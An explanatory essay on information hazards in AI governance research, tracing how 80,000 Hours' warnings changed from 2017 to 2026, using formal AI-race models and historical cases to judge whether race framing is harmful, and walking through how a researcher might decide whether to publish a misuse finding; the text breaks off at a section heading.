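# Information hazards in AI governance research: the 80,000 Hours cautions, and how to decide what to publish

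## What 80,000 Hours warns AI governance researchers about

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do as much good as possible. It is named after the approximate number of hours in a career and is part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to help others most. One career it recommends is AI governance research, the study of how governments, companies and international bodies make decisions about AI and how they should. In 2025, the organization narrowed its focus to helping the world safely reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Its career reviews, job board and one-to-one advice reach people who are choosing their first research topic or employer, and its advisers introduce some of them to funders.

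Since 2017, 80,000 Hours has warned AI governance researchers that they could accidentally make matters worse, sometimes just by what they say in public. The warning has changed a good deal since then, and the organisation's newest pages for researchers barely include it.

### True information that does harm

The term "information hazard," which describes one kind of accidental harm, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk of harm that arises when true information spreads or might spread. The information may cause the harm directly or enable someone to cause it. One of his examples is a burglar who knows where the money is and when the owners will be home.

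An idea hazard is a general idea that can cause harm when it spreads, even without the details. A thief who learns only that a common make of bicycle lock opens with a ballpoint pen can work out the rest himself. Bostrom's example is the atomic bomb. The idea of using a fission reaction to build one may be all the guidance a capable developer needs, and merely showing that a bomb works makes it more likely that someone else will succeed.

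An attention hazard comes from pointing at something that people already know or could easily find out. Suppose a residents' newsletter complains that the side gate of one block never locks. Anyone walking past could have noticed, but a burglar with a hundred buildings to choose from now knows where to start. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways of doing harm, so an attacker has to search for the effective ones, and defenders who discuss their worst weaknesses in public do part of that search for him. Information that is already in print may therefore still be unsafe to repeat.

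An information hazard is a risk, and it may never lead to harm. *What are information hazards?* (Convergence Analysis, 2020) gave the example of a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology, which can create an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. It also advised against calling all biological research an information hazard. Bostrom did not think that finding a hazard was enough to justify silence. He wrote that in many cases "the best response is no response", because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms.

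Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information. This matters for race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between countries or companies that one side must win. For example, an analyst might write that a rival state is a year away from a system that will give it military dominance. If the claim is true, it is an information hazard. If it is false or inflated, any panic that follows is a harm from misinformation, which Bostrom deliberately left out. Often nobody can tell which it is at the time of writing, since the claim is about the future. The distinction is still useful, because an exaggeration has little value and its author should correct it, while a true claim is useful to both honest and dangerous readers, so somebody has to weigh its benefits against its risks.

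### The warnings from 2017 to 2023

Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the earliest of these warnings in *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (2017). He told 80,000 Hours' readers that they could accidentally do more harm than good. They might, for instance, make an arms race more likely by promoting the idea that machine intelligence gives an advantage over rivals "without sufficiently discussing the importance of cooperation", or discredit a young field with poor analysis or sensational framing. He recommended caution and detailed discussion with experts.

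The guide objects to promoting half of an argument, but it still prints the hazardous idea itself. In an appendix, Nick Beckstead, who funded AI research at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, answered a question about the biggest breakthrough in AI policy so far. He named the possibility that a very fast jump in AI's abilities would give somebody "a decisive strategic advantage". Printing this is consistent with the warning if the setting is what counts, because the guide's introduction had already asked how to avoid a dangerous arms race, and its readers were people thinking of working on that question.

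Brundage placed the warning in his advice to people who put policy into practice, not in his advice to researchers. He treated publication separately, as an open research question about whether an organisation that builds AI should publish its papers and source code. Openness could speed up science and make it less likely that a single power dominates, but it could also help malicious users and accelerate a race. Brundage wanted principles worked out early, so that people could commit to beneficial kinds of openness without binding themselves to problematic kinds later. He did not use the term "information hazard", although his colleagues were using it. By autumn 2017, people working on AI strategy already listed information and attention hazards among the field's open research topics, along with arms races and the openness of research.

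The term "information hazard" appears in *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, a 2018 article by 80,000 Hours. The organisation has since revised the article, which now discusses the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, so the current wording may not date from the first version. Its example is a newcomer who learns that some new technology could be used as a weapon and cause a catastrophe. The natural impulse is to alert the public, so that policymakers come under pressure to develop countermeasures. This sometimes helps, but it can also make the threat "rise to the attention of bad actors", which 80,000 Hours calls an information hazard. Bostrom's more specific term is "attention hazard". Beginners are especially prone to this mistake because they often can't tell which facts are sensitive. The article also covers Bostrom's "unilateralist's curse",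 the tendency of a group to take too many risky actions when any one member can act alone.

80,000 Hours considers reducing the risk of human extinction a riskier area to work in than global health, and writes that within it "transformative AI policy and strategy might be the very riskiest that we recommend". It gives four reasons: people dispute whether the problem is legitimate, the field has no established reputation, success is hard to measure, and a main goal is to coordinate groups whose interests conflict. These reasons describe a fragile field, where a clumsy report could do damage without containing any sensitive information, and none of them is that AI governance researchers hold dangerous secrets. The article does include sensitive information in its general list of danger signs, but it illustrates this with an unnamed weapon technology and an airborne strain of HIV, and gives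 no example from AI.

80,000 Hours also gives publishing advice in its discussion of reputation. In a small field, any paper may be a promising student's first contact with the subject, so a run of mediocre work can put good people off. 80,000 Hours thinks this is much less of a concern in large, established fields, and that peer-reviewed or expert-approved work is probably fine. It suggests that an author who is still unsure consider sharing the work privately with a specific group.

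80,000 Hours worries that its article will discourage people from starting valuable projects, and names this as one of its biggest concerns. It also expects that cautious people, "the folks who least need this advice", will be the most likely to follow it. That would be a serious problem for any general warning about publishing, because the warning would keep careful work out of public view while careless work still appeared, lowering the average quality of what is published. In response, 80,000 Hours says only that perfectionism can be a mistake too, and that the risks are more pressing in some fields than in others.

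*Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, an 80,000 Hours career review from around the end of 2021, warns that "it's easy to make things worse by accident" and refers readers to the unilateralist's curse. It advises newcomers to spend their first few years learning the issues, meeting people and doing research "rather than pushing for a specific proposal", which treats research as the cautious option while they learn enough to act.

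In June 2023, 80,000 Hours replaced its earlier guidance with a much longer review of AI governance careers, written after ChatGPT had drawn wide public attention to the subject. A condensed version for the Effective Altruism Forum lists seven ways of doing accidental harm, including communicating about AI's risks "in a way that ratchets up geopolitical tensions", pushing a policy that crowds out a better one, and setting precedents that dangerous actors could exploit.

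The item on tensions is similar to Brundage's warning but broader. Brundage worried about people who advertise AI as a source of power. By 2023 the concern also covered people who describe its dangers, since a government can hear "this technology could be catastrophic" as a reason to develop it before its rivals do. 80,000 Hours added that advocacy can provoke a backlash or polarise opinion, and that it is hard to predict how an audience will receive a message. The list does not use the term "information hazard", though the review refers readers to the accidental-harm article, which does. In the same review, 80,000 Hours also told people testing their fit for research to write up their analyses and "share your work widely".

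### What the guidance says in 2026

80,000 Hours updated the 2023 review in August 2024, and by 2026 it had separate reviews for separate kinds of work. Its *AI policy in the US government* keeps part of the old list, including two items word for word: sending the message that the risks are under control when they aren't, and suppressing technology that would have been extremely beneficial. It adds "politicising AI safety" by tying it to one ideological camp, and drops the item about geopolitical tensions.

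So have four of the seven general precautions that accompanied the 2023 list, including having some humility about one's own views and avoiding actions that are hard to reverse. Those two bear most directly on publishing, because nobody can take back a published finding. 80,000 Hours now rates government work as more likely to do inadvertent harm than most other governance careers, partly because reversing a bad policy is much harder than correcting "a misguided think tank report". That is fair if the report's problem is a bad argument, but a correction doesn't help if the report is right and an attacker has read it.

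In its government review, 80,000 Hours refers would-be researchers to a companion page, *AI policy and strategy research*. In the version online in July 2026, the section on downsides begins with a warning from several experts that "a lot of research on AI governance may prove to be useless". Results take a long time to appear, and even when a government enacts a policy, it is hard to know whether a given piece of research made a difference, or "even whether the policy was overall good or bad". 80,000 Hours doesn't mention anywhere on the page that a publication might help an attacker or intensify a race. The remark about useless research is carried over from the 2023 review, which also had a separate list of harms that 80,000 Hours has since removed.

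80,000 Hours encourages publication more strongly than before. It tells beginners, "You don't need a formal publication process to start sharing your work", and suggests starting a blog or Substack newsletter and posting the link where other researchers will find it. This is good advice for someone writing a commentary on a bill. But the review also recommends work on methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities in AI systems, and its top organisations include Palisade Research, which studies what AI can do in cyberattacks and deception and takes the findings to policymakers. The review gives beginners drawn to that kind of work no guidance on which results to hold back.

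80,000 Hours treats rivalry between states similarly. Its review opens with a success story, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. The center's researchers began studying export controls in 2019, when AI policy was a niche subject, and later testified to Congress on how useful hardware controls might be. Chip export controls are now central to American AI policy towards China. The research may well have been valuable, but 80,000 Hours does not ask whether advice of this kind can also sharpen the rivalry, a question that follows from Brundage's warning.

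The only route to harm the research review names is taking a job at a leading AI company, which might help advance the technology. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) had put that worry more strongly, describing "a very real danger" that most such jobs speed up progress before adequate safety measures exist. This concern is about whom a researcher works for, not what they publish.

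80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research*, a review from April 2026, follows the same pattern. Macrostrategy is research into the largest questions about humanity's future, such as which threats remain unnoticed, and is the kind of work most likely to turn up an idea hazard. The review lists as downsides that jobs are scarce, progress is difficult, decision-makers may not listen, and some speculative questions might be better left until later. It does not list information hazards among them. 80,000 Hours advises newcomers to start a blog or write on the forums where other macrostrategy researchers will read their work.

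80,000 Hours gives no reason for the change. The newer reviews are shorter, so some material had to be cut. The field is also less fragile by the accidental-harm article's criteria. AI policy now has more legitimacy and a firmer reputation, though success is as hard to measure as ever and the parties still want different things. The change is also smaller than it looks. Brundage addressed his warning to practitioners, and the 2021 review recommended doing research before pushing proposals. Apart from the 2023 list, which covered the whole field, 80,000 Hours has mostly associated the danger with action and treated research as safer. Information hazards don't fit that division because the harm comes from the research itself.

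The explicit warnings are on older pages. Brundage's guide has a notice that its content is "likely to be outdated". 80,000 Hours uses the term "information hazard" in only one of these texts, the accidental-harm article. The 2026 review of policy research does not list either page in its further reading.

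## Judging whether a public argument could intensify a race

Brundage's 2017 warning was about arguments that make an arms race more likely. Such an argument does harm only through other people's decisions, so a writer can check each step that would lead to harm. First, someone in power comes across the argument and changes their mind about how much winning would be worth, how far the rival has got, or what the rival intends. They speed up in response, and the rival sees this and speeds up too. To go faster, one side or both cut back on safety.

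### What would show that each step holds

A text can change decision-makers' beliefs only if it reaches them and contains a claim they did not already believe. Good evidence of influence would be an official citing the text, a bill borrowing its distinctive claims, or a change of position soon after it appeared. A large readership is weaker evidence. So is shared vocabulary, because two people may have picked up the same phrase from a third.

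Evidence that a belief led to speeding up would be a decision, such as a bigger budget or an earlier release date, that the people responsible attribute to that belief. It matters whether the decision came before the argument, since officials often pick up an argument for something they had already decided to do. Opinion research can't settle this step, because an experiment may show that a race message changes what voters say they want, but not that it led a minister to change a budget.

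The rival's response is the hardest step to check because the evidence has to come from the rival's side. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on how the race with China shapes regulation, notes that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars have to infer its intentions from its public messaging and repeated revisions of its rules.

To judge the effect on safety, a writer should look for a dropped rule or a shortened testing period, with a competitor cited as the reason. This can happen even if the competitor never reacts, so a writer who is confident that Beijing will ignore an article has dealt with only part of the worry. A company that wants to defeat a safety bill only needs legislators to believe that China might catch up.

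### Why a close race is a dangerous one

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition pushes developers to take risks. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level, s, the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the higher score builds the AI first. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the other team wins without a disaster, the loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds the other winning. Enmity ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

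Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. The leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the follower has to make up the gap by being less careful, which means a safety level just below s − d. Winning that way is worth about s − d to the follower, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. So the follower undercuts whenever

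s − d > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of only d/e, capped at 1. If it were any more careful, the follower would overtake it, and if it were any less careful it would be taking a risk for nothing.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity falls to 0.25, safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster drops to 20%. If enmity stays at 0.5 but the lead shrinks to 0.1, safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

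A public argument can affect both d and e. An article claiming that the rival has nearly caught up reduces the leader's estimate of d. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that enmity can rise because the states are already rivals or because losing could badly damage a country's security. An author who exaggerates what the winner would gain can therefore raise e without expressing hostility toward the other side.

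### When it helps to know the rival's strength

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when the teams know less. Capabilities in their model range from zero up to a maximum, μ, and a higher μ means that skill counts for more compared with cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
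|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the safest case is always the one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the enmity between them and on how much skill matters. When two teams know only their own capability, weak teams take more risks, so the winner is reckless only if both are weak. When both capabilities are known to everyone, the winner takes risks whenever the teams are close. Armstrong and colleagues called this an information hazard, but the information in question is knowledge of teams' capabilities, such as a comparison of American and Chinese models. The result doesn't directly cover an essay about why AI matters strategically.

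Emery-Xu and colleagues dropped the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. In their model, a higher score improves a team's chance of winning by an amount that depends on a number m, which they call decisiveness. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss. When m is 6, a team whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 77% of the time, and as m approaches infinity, the model becomes the 2013 one. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In their main illustration, with enmity at 0.9, the threshold is about m = 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, because a team that can see it is far behind has little reason to take risks.

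They illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Americans believed they were behind and built quickly. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the American total had passed 1,000. Credible public figures for the Soviet arsenal might have prevented much of this buildup. Public information had the opposite effect in the case of Sputnik, also launched in 1957. It was a real demonstration by a close rival, and it set off a race in which the United States had its own satellite up within four months. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they are not an independent test of it.

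It isn't obvious whether decisiveness is high or low in AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a field is well established and developers know how effort turns into results. AI partly fits that description, since more computing power and data have steadily produced better systems. But an article on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, argues that AI knowledge leaks so quickly that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, and that the race has no finish line. If so, a small lead matters much less than it does in the models.

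Both models leave out most of what a researcher would want to know before publishing. Budgets are fixed, so a team can go faster only by being less safe. Nobody can bluff, spy or sign an agreement, and each country acts as a single decision-maker. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests cause disasters too, both teams became less careful, because each team's caution slowed only itself while its rival shared the benefit. For a writer, the most important limitation is that everyone in these models already understands the danger. Officials who think an AI disaster is science fiction will choose too little safety even without a rival. An article that changes their minds could make the race safer, but they would also learn from it how much is at stake.

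### What race framing has done so far

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of a race from the risks of talking about one. They worried that either the race or the talk could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They looked for ways of describing AI development that would encourage cooperation instead.

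In a follow-up essay quoted at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely a fiction, because a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win". He found the stronger versions of the story almost only in the West, where many of the people promoting it stood to gain from investment or looser rules. He thought the real race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) was between companies based mainly in the United States.

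The Chinese record mostly supports him. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions only exploring "development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state programme would need. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind that article, so the two sources are not independent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reaches a similar view, but says only that China isn't obviously racing "at any rate in public".

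There is better evidence that race framing weakens safety rules in the United States. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of powerful models, because the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later, advertisements for a moratorium on state AI laws used the same argument, according to Lawfare. These campaigns show that lobbyists expect the argument to work, but not how many votes it changed, and companies that dislike regulation would have opposed the rules anyway.

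### Testing some well-known cases

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He wrote that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage, that China was still in contention, and that the survival of the free world was at stake. He also argued for racing on safety grounds, writing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" because the leader could use part of its lead to make the technology safe. The 2013 model supports this, since a larger lead (d) allows more safety (s). But the essay could also raise e, which measures how much rivals mind losing. If a country doubles its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but e also doubles, from 0.5 to 1, safety stays at 0.4.

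The essay may have strengthened US officials' existing view of AI as a race, but nothing in this record links it to a particular government decision. A national commission had warned about China's AI progress in 2021, and the Biden administration restricted chip exports in October 2022, 20 months before the essay was published. The essay did influence investors. Many people read it, and Aschenbrenner soon started an investment fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

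A shared metaphor is weak evidence of who influenced whom. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) recounts that in November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Aschenbrenner's essay had come out five months earlier and may have influenced the commission, but the wartime comparison was much older. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI used it in 2017 at a meeting with American intelligence officials. He claimed that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way, and asked for billions in public funding so that OpenAI could compete. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

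The commission's recommendation shows that an official body had accepted the race framing, but it is a poor example of rhetoric leading to an actual race. The Trump administration, which took office two months later, talked constantly about winning, yet several of its senior advisers doubted that AGI was close. It also loosened some controls on selling advanced chips to China, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it was not consistently racing.

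China's reaction to the 2025 US AI Action Plan offers rare evidence of how race framing is received on the other side. The plan opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when it came out. At a meeting there, one Chinese participant said the opening made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This single remark suggests that race framing can weaken the people abroad whom a safety researcher would most like to help, though it isn't evidence that China spent more.

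The clearest documented influence of AI governance researchers is on the 2022 export controls. Transformer, citing reporting by WIRED, traces the key work to several people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the White House science office. Some of them moved from research into government, so their influence came through their jobs as well as their publications. Triolo (2025), in the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, writes that an early concern with anyone misusing advanced AI became a concern with China in particular, and that policy then turned to helping American companies reach AGI while slowing China down. If he is right, a warning that didn't mention a race could still become an argument for one.

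People also claim that warnings about AI helped to create the companies now leading its development. Part of this is well documented for Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI because its pace of progress alarmed them, and then built one of its main competitors. Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with global catastrophes, also gave OpenAI $30 million. So people who feared AI did help to build leading labs, but it is much harder to say whether AI would have advanced more slowly without them, or whether any particular article was responsible. Anthropic's founders, who had watched the technology from inside a leading lab, may not have needed an article to alarm them.

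### Would governments race anyway?

Many security scholars would think this much worry about wording is misplaced. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) treats the rivalry between the United States and China as a fact to manage. It argues that traditional arms control suits AGI badly and proposes alternatives, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Designing such a cartel requires describing what each side wants and fears. Rendall and colleagues, who argue against racing, also have to explain why a government might want to race.

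Supporters of racing often claim that China would race whatever the United States did. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that this argument is more common than the argument that a race would be worth it even if the United States provoked it. If China's pace is fixed, no article published in the United States can change it. But the evidence from Chinese plans does not suggest a fixed decision to race. Rendall and colleagues think China might still feel compelled to start racing if the race narrative takes hold.

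The same evidence should reassure a cautious researcher. Americans have talked loudly about an AI race since 2017, and their government has restricted China's access to advanced chips, yet China has not visibly begun a sprint to AGI. Another think tank paper is unlikely to provoke one if export controls have not. An ordinary article is more likely to do harm at home, where a lobbyist can quote it against a safety rule. The risk of provoking a rival is greater for someone who has inside knowledge of a new capability or can influence a senior official.

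Accurate writing about a rival can also prevent a race. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to take the atomic bomb seriously, later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. A researcher who can show that a rival is not close, or is not trying, gives officials a reason to slow down. Staying quiet would leave exaggerated claims about the rival unanswered.

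A government that talks about winning may still be willing to negotiate with its rival. In September 2026 President Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to a Wall Street Journal report that Transformer cites, his administration was considering official discussions with China about AI that same year, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent himself wrote on X that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

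Race framing can make talks harder to argue for in public, even where there is interest in them. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation on AI regulation at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists, conservatives criticised him for "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, said lawmakers who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. A researcher who publishes a case for cooperation can expect similar criticism, so it helps to say plainly what the United States would gain from cooperating.

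## Deciding whether, how and to whom to release a finding

An article about a rival's progress does harm only if people in power act on it, but a paper on how to misuse an AI system can help an attacker directly. Papers on misuse can also be among the most useful in AI governance, because legislators are unlikely to regulate a danger that nobody has described to them.

Suppose a researcher at a think tank has drafted a paper arguing that companies should have to check who uses a certain type of AI system. Her main evidence is a chapter on how somebody could misuse one. She wants the rule to pass, but she doesn't want the chapter to help anyone misuse such a system in the meantime.

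### What the paper adds

She can start by marking each claim in the chapter as widely known, published but obscure, or new. Newspapers have covered the general danger for years, and most of the supporting facts come from a dozen technical papers. The only new information is the result of her own test, in which a common safeguard failed. But the chapter also makes the scattered findings easier to use by explaining how they fit together and listing the references.

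Even the widely known part of a finding can be an attention hazard. The best-known evidence is a message on a computer that a journalist bought in Kabul after the American invasion. Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of al-Qaeda's leaders, wrote it to the group's military chief in April 1999. He said they had learned of chemical and biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying aloud about how easy they were to make. Pita and Gunaratna (2009), in *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, suggest that he may have had in mind William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington. Al-Zawahiri had also been reading a book on the subject, and he passed on a list of further reading from it.

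The message is good evidence that warnings can reach the wrong reader, but it doesn't show that they started the programme. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced al-Qaeda's interest to the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. The programme also failed. It began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and the scientist al-Qaeda first recruited never obtained a dangerous strain. Al-Zawahiri was drawn to the claim that these weapons were easy to make, but they weren't easy for his group. The researcher should therefore be especially careful when describing how easy misuse is, because exaggerating it misleads officials and encourages attackers.

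### Who would use it, and what they lack

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a framework for judging whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain from a publication only if they can use the knowledge and couldn't have got it another way. Shevlane and Dafoe place those who gain most in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. The zone differs for each part of a publication. An original insight helps strong teams that were already close to it, code helps people who couldn't have written it, and a trained model helps people who couldn't afford to train one.

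In 1999, al-Qaeda lacked a qualified microbiologist, laboratory materials and money. Al-Zawahiri thought that finding a specialist would be the fastest way to make progress. Another general article about the danger would not have given him any of these.

In the researcher's case, the most likely attacker may be someone who already knows how to misuse the system but can't get past the safeguard. That person lacks the information in her test result. The result may take up only half a page, but it could easily matter more than the rest of the chapter.

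Shevlane and Dafoe say that even if the most dangerous attackers already know a finding, a researcher should consider the whole population of wrongdoers, most of whom have fewer resources than a state. They also reject the arguments that somebody else will publish soon or that the existing literature already covers most of the finding. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is sound for guesses about what other people will publish, since a field where everyone relied on such guesses would hold nothing back. It seems too strict for facts that anyone can find in a minute, because leaving those out weakens the paper and barely hinders an attacker.

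### Comparing help to attackers with help to defenders

Defenders gain from a release if they didn't already know about the problem and can do something about it. Whether they can act depends on whether a good defence exists, how many people would work on one, and how hard it would be to put in place.

Software usually does well on this test. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a flaw on their own. So Shevlane and Dafoe think it is often right to publish a flaw once the maker has had time to fix it.

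In biology, publishing a finding can help attackers more than defenders. Nobody has developed an HIV vaccine after decades of work, and a paper that helped someone make a comparable virus would do little to help doctors fight it. The case for publishing would be much stronger if scientists could develop a treatment quickly. The decision depends on how fast and how widely people can deploy a defence, which varies within each field.

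One field's publishing habits can work badly in another. In 2003 a computer security researcher described how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Publishing flaws was normal in his field, but locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to give up master keys and change the locks, building by building.

Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI misuse to resemble the locks more than the software, because it often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice by phone, and a software patch can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would do net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases. They reasoned from general features of the field and did not measure what happened after particular papers came out. They also left out the other benefits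 of openness, including scientific progress and the public's ability to hold laboratories to account. A bad result on their test therefore counts against publishing a paper, but the paper may still be worth publishing.

Both legislators and the company that makes the system could use the researcher's finding to defend against attacks. The company might fix its safeguard in weeks if she told it how the test worked. Legislators could take years to pass a rule, and attackers could read the chapter in the meantime. Publishing the details of the test would therefore do little for either group that a private report to the company couldn't do better.

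### Whether the argument needs the sensitive part

A simple test is to delete the sensitive passage and see whether the recommendation still follows. Officials deciding whether companies should check their users, for example, need to know how bad the misuse could be, what sort of person could carry it out and why existing safeguards won't stop it, but not how to reproduce it.

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and three colleagues warned in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence that AI software for designing medicines could be misused. A Swiss government laboratory had invited Urbina's company, which used such software, to give a talk on the subject. The company set its program to seek out toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and in under six hours it proposed 40,000, including known chemical weapons. Nobody made or tested any of them. The paper described the result but left out details of the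 method, which Urbina and his colleagues made available to the journal's reviewers.

Ekins, the company's chief executive, later wrote in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the Swiss laboratory approved the article before submission. He and his co-authors had already censored themselves, but the editor and reviewers removed more details, and publication took five months.

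The argument still held without the omitted details. *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, an article in Scientific American, reports that the team later briefed the White House science office. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, points out that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such software, but not that the new molecules were toxic. A policy argument about access to the software needs only evidence of how easily it can be redirected.

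Leaving things out had a drawback, though. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, told Scientific American that regulation could be premature unless somebody showed that the technology could readily lead to weapons. Her objection is fair, but fully answering it would require work that nobody should publish. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought that once the researchers had demonstrated a potential threat, "their obligation was not to push it any further." Withholding the method also didn't hide the idea, since any reader now knew that the approach worked. Ekins himself asked "should it have even happened?" while listing the good that came of publishing.

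The think tank researcher can take the test out of her chapter and write that current safeguards are unreliable. If an official doubts this, she can show the evidence to someone qualified to judge it.

### Consulting people who may disagree

The researcher may not be the only person with this finding, and *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why that should make her more careful. When several people can each release something, the one most optimistic about releasing it decides for everyone, even if they all mean well.

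Their model gives a simple illustration. Suppose ten researchers have the same finding, and publishing it would actually be worth −1, where anything below zero does more harm than good. Each estimates the value honestly, with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. Someone will wrongly favour publication if their error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of the ten makes this mistake is

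1 − (1 − 0.16)¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

So they publish 82% of the time. If publication required six votes out of ten, it would happen about 0.2% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues use the hydrogen bomb as a real example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had kept it secret. Staff at The Progressive, an American magazine, believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. Whether they were right is debatable, but one group's decision was enough to make the mechanism public.

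The same arithmetic shows how good papers get blocked. Suppose publication is worth +1, any of the ten can veto it, and each wrongly thinks it harmful 16% of the time. Somebody will then block it 82% of the time, whereas a majority vote would let it through about 99% of the time. A researcher who drops a paper as soon as one adviser objects therefore replaces a bias towards publishing with an equally strong bias against it.

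Both 82% figures depend on the errors being independent, and in a small field they rarely are. People read the same reports, work for the same few organisations and share blind spots. If half of the variance in everyone's error came from a common source, each figure would fall to about 54%. If everyone made exactly the same error, ten people would be no different from one, and both figures would drop to 16%. The majority vote would then also be wrong 16% of the time, so asking nine like-minded colleagues would add very little.

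So she should look for advisers who are likely to see the matter differently. A specialist in the kind of misuse she describes could tell her whether the safeguard result is as useful to an attacker as she fears. Someone who would have to defend against that misuse could say what they need to know, and a critic of secrecy might notice that she is about to cut the only convincing part. Getting each person's view before they hear the others' would help keep them from all adopting the first speaker's mistake. Since consulting people also spreads the finding, she can begin with a general description and show the details only to those who need them.

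Sometimes there is nobody safe to ask. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a person in this position imagine how the others would vote, or require a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of their model, a person who is the only one able to act should go ahead if the estimated value is above zero, but when four people are able to act, each should wait for an estimate of about 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the unilateralist's curse is not a flaw in every group of decision-makers.

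Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle looks doubtful when they test it against history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* centres its case against the principle on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders. The second answer matters for a policy researcher because she learns little from agreement among the people she consults if they are all insiders with something to lose from publication.

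### Choosing a form of release

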